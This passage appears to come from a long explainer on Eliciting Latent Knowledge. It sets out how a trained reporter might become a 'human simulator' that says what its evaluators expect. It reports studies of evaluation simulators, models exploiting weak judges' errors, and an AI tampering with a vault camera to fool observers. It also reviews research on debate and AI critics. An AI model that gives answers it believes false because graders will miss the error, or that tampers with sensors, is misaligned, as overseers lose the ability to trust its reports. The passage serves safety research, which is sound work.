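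The honest model wastes bits by describing language twice, once in its translation and once in its model of people, who also use language. Christiano's remedy was to use the translation to help specify the model of people. Training would first fix both ways of answering and half of the world model, which takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, including the facts about how people answer questions, and keep only versions in which the two ways of answering agree on the training set. Very few of the people one could describe use words correctly, so this condition rules out most versions and saves about 10,000 bits. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, which only matches the dishonest model, so Christiano proposed a separate step to favor honesty.

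He then found a case, described in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, that the remedy did not appear to handle. Copying human answers may be simpler than answering honestly, even if the AI has no other use for a model of people. The translation could be longer than a description of the whole human picture of the world, as in the Game of Life example. People may have arrived at that picture by looking for simple models that predict well, in which case its description should be short.

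Christiano and colleagues centered the ELK report on this later case, in which the reporter builds its own model of people. They discuss reuse of the predictor's model only in an appendix. They give two reasons for this focus. First, methods that stop a reporter from borrowing the predictor's knowledge of people don't seem to stop it from building its own model, which may still be simpler than translating. Second, the standalone version needs fewer assumptions, since it applies even when the predictor's subject has nothing to do with people. They call the change of focus a small step forward.

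It is a sensible choice for finding methods that never fail, but it is less informative about how the failure is likely to arise. The same appendix says that if the predictor and the reporter are trained together, reuse seems "almost inevitable". So anyone checking whether a particular system will become a human simulator should look first at what the system has already learned about people. A method that only prevents reuse might help a lot in practice, even though it fails the worst-case standard. One such idea, mentioned in a summary in the comments on the optimism post, was to keep the AI from learning about people at all. The follow-up post that examined this idea concluded that it would be hard to do.

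Christiano and colleagues also considered whether the people the predictor models could make honesty easier to learn, and were quite skeptical. A direct translator might save some description length by helping to specify how those people answer questions, but a human simulator specifies this just as well.

### How exact the picture was

The human simulator is better defined than the honest reporter. Outside the Game of Life, one can specify the simulator by describing how a person reasons, but nobody can define a correct translation in general. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* likewise models human answering as ordinary probabilistic inference from observations, and honest answering as inference followed by a map *c* from the AI's states to human ones. It assumes that a suitable *c* exists.

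A commenter on *A problem and three ideas* objected to this gap, arguing that because people set up the training, any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. The two models may then differ only in whether they imitate people directly or indirectly. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but that imitating people is clearly something different, since everyone agrees that people can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that outputs "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter, took control of the drives holding the surveillance logs, and erased the traces. The commenter responded that "no one" is ambiguous, because it could mean "no one without permission".

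Both have a point. This kind of ambiguity would matter for a definition of honesty that had to cover every question. But the answer about the datacenter is wrong on either reading if the visitor was a burglar.

Christiano and colleagues compare their informal style to that of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, believing it could be formalized. They treat a vague counterexample that is hard to make precise as a warning sign. But they prove no theorem about the two reporters and make no claim about which one training would find. Friedl and colleagues gave a formal treatment in 2026, under narrower assumptions.

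### How readers took it

People who later reviewed the report tended to praise its method and presentation more than any particular result. One reviewer, who had entered the prize contest, found most of the value in seeing the game between builder and breaker played out. Another suspected that the wider audience didn't realize how old the problem was, but still gave Christiano, Cotra and Xu full credit for how they presented it.

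Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (July 2022) starts by comparing how two language models answer the question of what happens if you break a mirror. An early model says that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one predicts seven years of bad luck. A trainer could mark superstitious answers wrong and sensible ones right, but these marks are as consistent with the rule "say what the questioner thinks is the truth" as with "tell the truth". Alexander imagines someone asking an AI that learned the first rule for a superintelligent insight, and the AI replying that the person's outgroup causes all problems.

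Alexander explains the tie between the two reporters correctly, but his wording brings back some of the confusion that the definitions had removed. He describes the bad reporter as saying what it thinks people "want to hear" in one place and what the questioner "expected to hear" in another. Only the second phrase fits a human simulator. He also calls the vault's AI "a reward-getting machine", which suggests a motive that the argument doesn't need.

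The mirror example illustrates a different failure. The advanced model repeats the superstition because it continues text the way people on the internet would, and many of them have written that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A human simulator would answer this question correctly because the person grading the answer knows it is a superstition.

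## Training on questions people can answer

The obvious way to train a reporter is to grade it only on cases where people are sure of the right answer and hope its honesty carries over to cases where they are not. Christiano and colleagues use this as their baseline. The training cases come from a weak AI whose tampering anyone can spot, as with the cloth over the camera in the earlier example.

The hope is reasonable because the predictor must work out what is happening in the vault before it can forecast the footage, which leaves the reporter little to work out for itself. Putting the predictor's result into words seems the most natural way to answer a question. More general evidence about neural networks also supports the hope. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which networks learned simpler functions earlier in training. It conjectures that a language model with a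 good grasp of the relevant concepts may correct some of its trainers' mistakes, because the intended behavior is simpler than behavior that reproduces them.

Training on questions people can answer relies on the training method's inductive bias to favor the right reporter. Mistakes in the labels can counteract a helpful bias, and even with perfect labels the bias may favor the wrong reporter.

### Mistakes with a pattern

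Suppose people label 10,000 cases by answering whether the diamond is still there, and they get ten wrong. In all ten, a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy that looked the same on camera, so the labelers answered "yes". These errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern that a model can learn. The direct translator answers "no" in these cases and disagrees with ten labels, while the human simulator answers "yes" and has a loss of zero.

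Now suppose the labelers understood all the footage but pressed the wrong key ten times. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude, and the labelers concluded correctly, so both it and the direct translator disagree with those ten labels.

| 10,000 labels | Direct translator's loss | Human simulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random slips | 10 | 10 |
| Ten glass copies labeled as the diamond | 10 | 0 |

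Random labeling errors don't remove the human simulator's advantage. If the labels contained 500 random errors as well as the ten glass copies mislabeled as the diamond, the direct translator would disagree with 510 labels and the human simulator with 500, a difference of ten, the same as without the random errors. A reporter could memorize the random errors, but it would need a separate exception for each, and those exceptions wouldn't help it predict labels in new cases. The rule "a convincing copy counts as the diamond" covers all ten glass copies and also applies to new ones.

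Random errors are easier to remove, too. If each labeler slips once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, a majority vote of three labelers will be wrong only about three times in a million, whereas the glass copy fools all three. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction. It treats the human as a source of partly random answers that an oversight procedure can query. Querying the human enough times removes the noise, but the procedure also has to remain safe when the human is systematically wrong.

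Yudkowsky argues that even accidental labeling errors can be predictable. In his strawberry example, the woman at the button slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries explains that label, but an AI that takes account of banana peels on the control room floor can predict it. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on how much the model can observe and understand.

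The example reflects a general argument about causes. A strawberry on the pedestal causes the woman to see it, which causes her to judge that it is a strawberry, which causes her to press the button. A concept near the end of this chain, such as "whatever makes her press the button", covers both her lapses and the fact that strawberries usually make her press it, while the concept "strawberry" leaves out her lapses. Given enough understanding, the best predictor of the labels will therefore always involve the woman and the button.

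Yudkowsky doubts that developers could simply forbid the AI to use her psychology, because its concept of a strawberry might become complex enough to contain a hidden model of her reactions. But in 2016 he thought machine learning might offer a solution. An algorithm might gather everything it infers about her into one part of its model, or developers might cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI had learned it well enough. He also suggested a toy experiment in which simulated labelers make regular mistakes and the AI can press the button itself.

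His tone was much darker in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He argues that because human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", the best explanation of their answers is a psychological one that includes the errors. He also argues that an AI that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximized them would kill the raters.

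Yudkowsky is right about the best possible predictor, but training may not find it. Christiano and colleagues note that by "best possible" he may mean the most natural predictor, or the one that would do best if the data kept growing. In the example, the glass copies change the loss by ten in 10,000. If the training method favors honest answers strongly enough, ten labels may not outweigh that bias.

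### Why the ELK report put label errors second

Christiano and colleagues accept that, in some sense, the direct translator can match the human simulator's loss only if the labels contain no systematic errors. They leave this issue to an appendix, mainly because even perfect labels would only make the two losses equal, so the training method has to change anyway. Until the new method is known, it is hard to say what data it would need, or what "perfect" would mean for that data.

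They also expect that breaking the tie would help with the errors. A method that favored the direct translator on perfect data would still favor it if the data contained a few mistakes, with the margin depending on the strength of the preference. It makes sense to measure that margin before deciding whether labelers can stay within it. They also know of several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and think the inductive bias is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

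This order suits theoretical work. A developer with a real dataset faces the two problems in reverse order, because real labels contain systematic errors. If there are enough errors, the human simulator achieves the lower loss, so inductive bias doesn't determine the outcome.

### Finding and removing the errors

One remedy is the looser comparison described earlier, which penalizes only clearly worse answers. It removes disagreements over wording but doesn't help with the glass copies, because the labelers are confident in those cases and will mark "it's gone" as clearly worse than "it's still there".

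To catch confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues propose an AI critic that points out how a labeler might be wrong, for example by noting that a glass copy of the diamond would look the same on camera. The labeler can then decline to judge, which does little harm as long as people are still sure about enough other cases. Christiano and colleagues think criticism should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgments and the truth, since such an AI must understand clearly how people reason.

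Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might talk people into doubting anything, and they hope that procedures such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, would protect against this. Help from AI doesn't remove human bias, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in procedures meant to help people check AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a related danger in research done by AI agents, where optimization concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A critic's mistakes could become similarly hard to catch if developers rewarded it for objections that labelers found persuasive.

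Even with a perfect critic, every case that a labeler declines to judge drops out of the training data. The cases that remain are easier and less like the ones the owner cares about.

Another way to get a clean dataset is to need fewer labels. A set of a billion labels has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes if the error rate is one per billion, while a set of 10,000 has a 90% chance even if the rate is one per 100,000. But Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of speeding up learning would favor the human simulator. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may be able to reuse the predictor's model of people. They also suspect that an honest reporter will need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complex compared with the predictor.

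Their last suggestion is to recheck the most influential labels. Suppose the training method would favor an honest reporter, but a few bad labels have led it to favor the human simulator. Developers could set aside some situations in which the two reporters would disagree, and estimate how much each training label affects the reporter's answers there. Influence functions can make these estimates from the gradient of the loss. The ten glass-copy labels should have the largest effects. The developers can then discard them or have the stones tested, which they could afford for ten cases but perhaps not for 10,000. This works only if there are few bad labels. If glass copies had fooled the labelers 2,000 times, no small group of labels would explain the reporter's behavior.

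### When every label is right

If all the remedies work and the labels are perfect, the two reporters again score equally in training, and adding more easy cases would not separate them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to flipping a coin. The comparison fits the developers' ignorance, but a real training method might have an inductive bias that produces the same reporter every time, and the training results wouldn't show which one.

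Friedl and colleagues turned this informal argument into theorems in June 2026. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable. Circles stand for chance events, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the reward, which they call utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

Their introductory example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its answer is the decision in the diagram. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was out. The developers see only the same report, so they cannot reward the AI directly for being right about the sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

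A change in circumstances is an intervention on the diagram, and the intervention replaces the probabilities of some variables with new ones. For example, moving to a hotter country might raise the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every change. A policy gives the probability of each answer for each input. The agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward after every change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and a second weather station checks the answers. A robustly capable agent that knows about the jam stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

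### Honest answers and true answers

In this framework, an honest answer is the agent's own best guess, and a truthful answer matches the real value of the variable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but untrue. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes somebody has bribed them, and so overrules a correct report. That call is also honest but untrue. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but used a bad model of the world.

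Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The agent's observations must be enough to determine the right answer, and its ability to use them must be above some threshold. Its best guess is then always correct.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which links performance to knowledge. Write δ for the agent's regret, the expected reward it misses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret stays below δ under all the relevant changes, the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most some constant *k* times δ. When the observations determine the answer, its true probability is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least

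1 − *k*δ

and gives every other answer at most *k*δ. Once *k*δ falls below one half, the true answer must be the agent's best guess. With *k* = 5, for instance, a regret of 0.05 guarantees that the truth gets at least 75%.

The theorem applies only if the observations settle the question with certainty, and a weather report rarely does that for sunshine. It holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. A reporter in training can meet this last condition, but not if its answers decide which plan the SmartVault carries out.

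Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent lacks information. If the referee is rewarded for each call that an infallible video review confirms, the best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right. Statisticians have long used scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Friedl and colleagues point out that such rules work on somebody who expects to receive the reward. But ELK requires a system that stays honest after training, when there may be nobody grading its answers.

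### The evaluation simulator

The video review is the unrealistic part of the story, so Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. In their example, an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. Later, the AI will judge code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect.

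An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess as its answer. It generalizes the human simulator to include evaluators that aren't human. For example, if an automatic test suite supplied the labels, an evaluation simulator would call code correct whenever it would pass the tests.

Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, in some training circumstances, the verdict the evaluator is most likely to give about the code differs from the one most likely to be true, given everything the agent can observe.

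Suppose the AI notices a subtle timing bug in a piece of code. It gives the code a 2% chance of being correct, but there is a 90% chance that the engineer will miss the bug and mark the code "correct". Answering "correct" gives an average reward of 0.9, and answering "incorrect" gives 0.1. A robustly capable agent takes the higher reward, so it gives an answer that it considers almost certainly false. The argument requires an agent that notices the bug, because a weaker AI that missed it would give the same wrong answer honestly.

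This definition of a learnable mistake does not cover every error the engineer makes. If the engineer missed such bugs only 30% of the time, answering "incorrect" would earn an average reward of 0.7, and honesty would still earn the most. Similarly, image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct digit remains the most common label. But suppose the engineer misses 80% of the bugs in long files and few in short ones. An AI that notices this will earn more by calling long files with such bugs correct. As an agent learns more about its evaluator, errors that used to be harmless can become learnable, as Yudkowsky's banana peel example illustrates.

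Theorem 5.2 covers perfect labels, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training circumstances but makes one in some others. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

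The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same policies are best for both goals, so the training environment is ambiguous between them. An agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible in all circumstances gets a perfect score in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When asked about code whose bug the engineer can't see, this agent gives the same wrong answer as the engineer. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend.

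### What the impossibility result rules out

The result means that developers can't identify an honest reporter by its training score alone. Suppose a developer trains 50 candidate reporters on perfectly labeled code, throws out every one that makes a mistake, and picks one of the rest. An evaluation simulator wouldn't be thrown out. Requiring a minimum level of capability doesn't help, because it removes incompetent agents but leaves both capable honest reporters and capable evaluation simulators.

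Theorem 5.2 doesn't give the probability that a method will fail. A method that produced an evaluation simulator once in a million runs would fail to produce an honest agent "with certainty", and so would one that failed every time. The difference between these failure rates doesn't matter under the ELK report's worst-case standard, but it may be what matters most to a developer deciding whether to use a method.

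The proof relies mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that a strategy may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. Those agents include the evaluation simulator by definition. The proof uses no facts about neural networks or gradient descent. The paper's abstract claims more than the theorem proves, since it rules out certainty for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. Such a strategy could still have an inductive bias that always led to honest answers.

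Whether a strategy is indifferent also depends on what its developers know. If somebody proved that gradient descent on a certain kind of network always finds the direct translator, the same training would no longer be indifferent. The theorem is therefore compatible with easy-to-hard training working well in practice. It shows that developers can't conclude from good training results that the method works unless they also know something about how it generalizes.

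Methods that look inside the model also remain possible. The two reporters compute their answers differently, so a loss that depended on the computation could distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to provide feedback during training.

The agent and the developers are assumed to share the same concepts, so an honest agent has nothing to translate. The theorem applies even so, which means the ambiguity doesn't come from ontology mismatch. But shared concepts may also make honest answering especially simple. The agent only has to report its best guess about a variable, while an evaluation simulator also needs a model of the evaluator. A bias toward simple solutions could then favor honesty. That advantage may disappear when the AI's concepts are unfamiliar to people and the translation is long, as in the Game of Life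 example.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to influence generalization by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the simulated evaluator's suggestibility, which each prompt stated. Afterward, the prompt stated a suggestibility of zero, which was lower than any level used in training.

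The rate of wrongly accepted sums was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards and 47.6% when the stated levels were random. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, six of which learned to follow the description and three of which did not. In a second experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles was even-handed 64.8% of the time when asked to be unbiased, compared with 49.8% when the training included no such descriptions. The model had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the method restored only part of its even-handedness.

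Both experiments require someone who can describe how the evaluator goes wrong. A developer could do this for the glass copies after discovering them. For tampering that nobody has thought of, the best description would be something like "an evaluator who is never fooled". A model could take that to mean a very careful person watching the same footage.

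## Getting labels that an ordinary observer could not give

The two reporters do equally well in training on easy cases because every label comes from somebody who watched the footage. The direct translator would do better if the training data also included cases that fool an observer but whose true answer somebody knows in another way, because the human simulator would get those cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues work through three ways to label such cases. Each rules out the bad reporter that the previous method allowed, but allows a more capable one.

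### The operator labels the footage

A trusted person takes over the SmartVault's controls, tries to fool the people watching the footage, and then labels the result. This person knows what happened because they planned it.

Suppose people could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer with the same footage and the same list of actions thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator labels the case "tampering", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong. If operators and observers both picked vulnerabilities at random, an observer who checked three would miss the right one 97 times in 100. A few dozen such cases would give this reporter a clearly higher loss than the direct translator, which reports the tampering whenever the predictor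 has recognized it and is wrong only when the operator has fooled the predictor too.

But the operator and the observer still think in the same concepts, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A more thorough reporter can therefore check the actions against all 100 vulnerabilities and notice that they exploit number 9. It can't draw every possible conclusion, since an operator could encrypt a message that an equally clever observer would take impossibly long to decipher. The surviving reporter does the best inference it can with human concepts.

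Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough to restore the tie. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the camera has been hacked, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the reporter should be able to as well. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator is wrong too. Their argument depends on the reporter having enough computation for all this inference, so a penalty on computation might still help.

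The two reporters give different answers once the SmartVault's AI knows something that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt computer memory under conditions that look harmless. People reasoning with human concepts would not discover the attack, however careful they were.

A reporter trained on operators' labels may still fail to report the attack. Operators know about their own tampering, but a human operator could have carried out this attack only by accident, and would have been as surprised as the observer. Christiano and colleagues concede that an accident this improbable isn't the best explanation for the plan. A better one might be that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions, but that would not make the predicted labels more trustworthy.

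### People with AI assistants

When observers lack the concepts they need to give a label, the remedy is to learn them. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser range measurements to a person, who has the same data as the drone but can't interpret it. The drone therefore has a much better idea of the shapes around it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. They propose that AI assistants should do much of this work, so that human understanding might keep pace with the AI's.

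The assistants could themselves be misaligned. Several proposals try to avoid this by training them only on tasks that people can break down, step by step, into pieces small enough to check. One is debate before a human judge. There are two others:

- In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI, and the next AI learns to produce the combined answer by itself.
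- In recursive reward modeling, AI systems that people have trained on easier tasks help them evaluate the next system on a harder one.

All three proposals have unsolved problems. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that one of them works and produces assistants that honestly report what they find. An operator with such assistants might discover the transistor effect, use it to tamper with the camera, and label the footage correctly. A reporter that relied on the old human concepts would get that case wrong.

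These labels still don't rule out a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the budget allows. Simulating that person in full would mean simulating several assistants as capable as the reporter itself, so the reporter can only approximate the person. This makes its job harder and leaves fewer cases in which it misses tampering.

Some cases may remain because the predictor and the people learn in different ways. Gradient descent changes the predictor in whatever way improves its forecasts, while people change their picture of the world in ways they understand. The Alignment Research Center's contest call describes a gap between what the two processes can learn with similar computing resources. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could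 take much more computation to train. A solution to ELK must use only a little more computation than training the ordinary AI, so the assistants might reach that limit before people had learned everything the predictor has learned.

This counterexample is less certain than the earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues say only that gradient descent could plausibly learn things that groups of people doing science cannot. They would accept an argument to the contrary, but nobody had given them one.

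### Adopting the best model that a search can find

If gradient descent finds better models of the world than science does, people could use a similar search to improve their own. Imitative generalization searches for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. A neural network first learns to predict how people, with help from AI, would forecast footage after adopting any given change. The search then tries many changes on this network and keeps the one that produces the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

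With *m* for a change, and *b*, *a* and *v* for the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage as before, the search looks for the *m* with the highest score:

Score(*m*) = log P(*m*) + Σ log P(*v* | *b*, *a*, *m*), summed over all recordings

P(*m*) is how probable people find the change before they see the recordings. The other term measures how well they would have predicted each recording if they had believed *m*.

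Suppose the vault's camera sometimes freezes, and the search compares two explanations. One is that damp air makes it freeze at random. The other is that a pulse in the wiring corrupts its memory. People initially think the damp explanation is ten times as probable. On each of ten recordings, someone who believed the damp explanation would have given what happened a probability of 0.5, and someone who believed the pulse explanation would have given it 0.9. The recordings therefore favor the pulse by a factor of 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. Dividing by the initial factor of ten leaves the pulse ahead by about 36 to 1.

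An operator can then use the winning explanation to tamper with the camera and label the footage. The labels would reflect the best model the available computation can find, which may contain ideas that science would take far longer to reach. A reporter that simulates the best-informed scientist would get some of these cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues call the method even more speculative than training honest assistants, but they again assume that its technical problems have solutions.

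### When the familiar concepts are gone

Imitative generalization can fail because of ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic concepts the AI reasons with and those people use. The method works if the search adds facts about transistors to people's understanding of the world without changing their concepts of "diamond" and "robber". But the model that predicts best may have no variable for either. People who adopted it could forecast the camera footage perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

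It would be worse if the model kept the word but changed its meaning without anyone noticing. A variable labeled "diamond" might come to mean whatever will look like a diamond on camera, and the labels would then contain the same mistake as before.

In the usual picture of such a mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for making up examples but don't consider it very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier cases, because people could study how the atoms make up the objects. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do, for example if it forecast events from alien principles of sociology without referring to what any individual wants or believes.

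The main concern in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is models whose reasoning is too messy to describe as either higher-level or lower-level than ours. The report says that some of the internal structure of the large language models of 2021 was recognizable, but most of the rest was not. It also says it is plausible that such models think mostly in human concepts and that researchers just have to find those concepts.

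People would at least have the new model to study. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns the simulation's output into video. Working out that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running simulation to familiar things might take only a few years. The right match might "click into place" once somebody found it.

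They don't accept this as a solution, because they want to know how people would recognize the right match for any model they might receive. Without such a method, people still face the original problem. They have a model that makes excellent predictions and can label some examples, but if they search for a reporter that fits those labels, they may find a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether finding this match, the old problem of ontology identification, made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They thought much of the rest might come from predictors that do their own learning or pursue goals internally.

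### A family of simulators

Christiano and colleagues still call all the surviving reporters "human simulators", although they differ greatly in ability. In the earlier formula, *S*(*q*, *z*) = *r*(*q*, *i*(*o*(*z*))), *o* is the same for all of them. A better evaluator improves *i*, the way a person draws conclusions from the footage and the actions. If people have learned new concepts, *r* changes too, because it takes the answer from those concepts.

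The table shows which kinds of tampering each reporter would catch, assuming that the predictor understands all of them.

| What the tampering relies on | Simulates an ordinary observer | Simulates a perfectly thorough person | Simulates the best-informed person | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloth over the camera | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Vulnerability 9 | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
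| An effect that AI-assisted science can discover | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| An effect that only gradient descent has found | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |

Better evaluators reduce the number of failures, but they can eliminate them only if they can recognize everything the predictor can. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect labels also applies to a person with excellent assistants, as long as something outside training can still fool that person.

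Friedl and colleagues recognize that better tools can turn a hidden fact into an observable one. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846. But they doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

### Whether fewer failures would be enough

For a developer who doesn't need a guarantee, shortening the list may be most of what matters. If people with assistants can recognize every kind of tampering an AI is likely to attempt, a reporter that simulates them will protect the diamond about as well as a direct translator would. Christiano and colleagues expect that even some of the simplest approaches would play a role in a practical attempt to align AI.

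Assistance protects less the harder the AI searches. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 fooled an unassisted observer, and a search of 1,000 plans had a 63% chance of including such a plan. If assistance reduces the share of these plans to one in 100,000, the chance falls to 1%, but a search of 100,000 plans brings it back to 63%. The evaluator therefore has to improve about as fast as the search grows. This favors assistance that improves with the AI, such as a critic built from the same model.

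Researchers can measure whether assistance helps people give more accurate labels on questions they can't answer alone, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them question a language model. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

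Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is needed. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Debate has done better when compared with a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they watched two AI systems argue opposite sides, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to one adviser. The debaters and the adviser could all cite reference sources.

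However, the adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it defended a falsehood about half the time. When it argued against people who had been right at first, only 49.3% stayed right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can bias this kind of comparison in favor of debate.

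In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, when people judged alone, to 57.6%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, which made the false statement more attractive, so part of the gain from debate came from correcting a misconception.

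ELK needs labels only where people are confident. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgments in the same pool. A quarter of the confident labels were still wrong, and if those errors had a pattern, a reporter could learn it.

The kind of help people get also affects how accurate their labels are. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than people were, but people did better on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised their accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing them its reasoning and verdicts helped when the AI was right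 but misled them when it was wrong.

Combining the AI's ratings where it was confident with the majority vote of people who had seen the evidence where it wasn't gave an accuracy of 91.3%. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The study took its correct answers from high-quality human raters, so it couldn't measure errors that those raters would also make.

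Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker language model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. The judge saw the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's opinion of it. The critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of trusting them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, a person overseeing a much more capable AI would easily meet the first condition but might struggle with the second, because some of the critic's claims could be too hard to check.

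Training a reporter would also reinforce any wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve math problems, using rewards from a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticize solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answers.

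This is the best evidence that a better evaluator helps in practice, because the judge had to withstand a model that was being trained to win its approval. In early experiments, though, the judge favored longer criticisms, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining difficult points. They could confirm that the judge's verdicts were still reliable because the math problems had known answers, a check that would be impossible for tampering that only the predictor understands.

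## Penalizing the human simulator for its size, speed or inputs

A simulator of the person who made the labels can reproduce them, however good they are. The direct translator reaches the same answers by a different computation, which may be smaller, faster or based on different parts of the predictor. Developers can add a penalty to the loss, called a regularizer, so that training favors some solutions over others. Christiano and colleagues looked for one that would penalize the human simulator.

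With a regularizer, training minimizes

Total = *L* + λ × *C*

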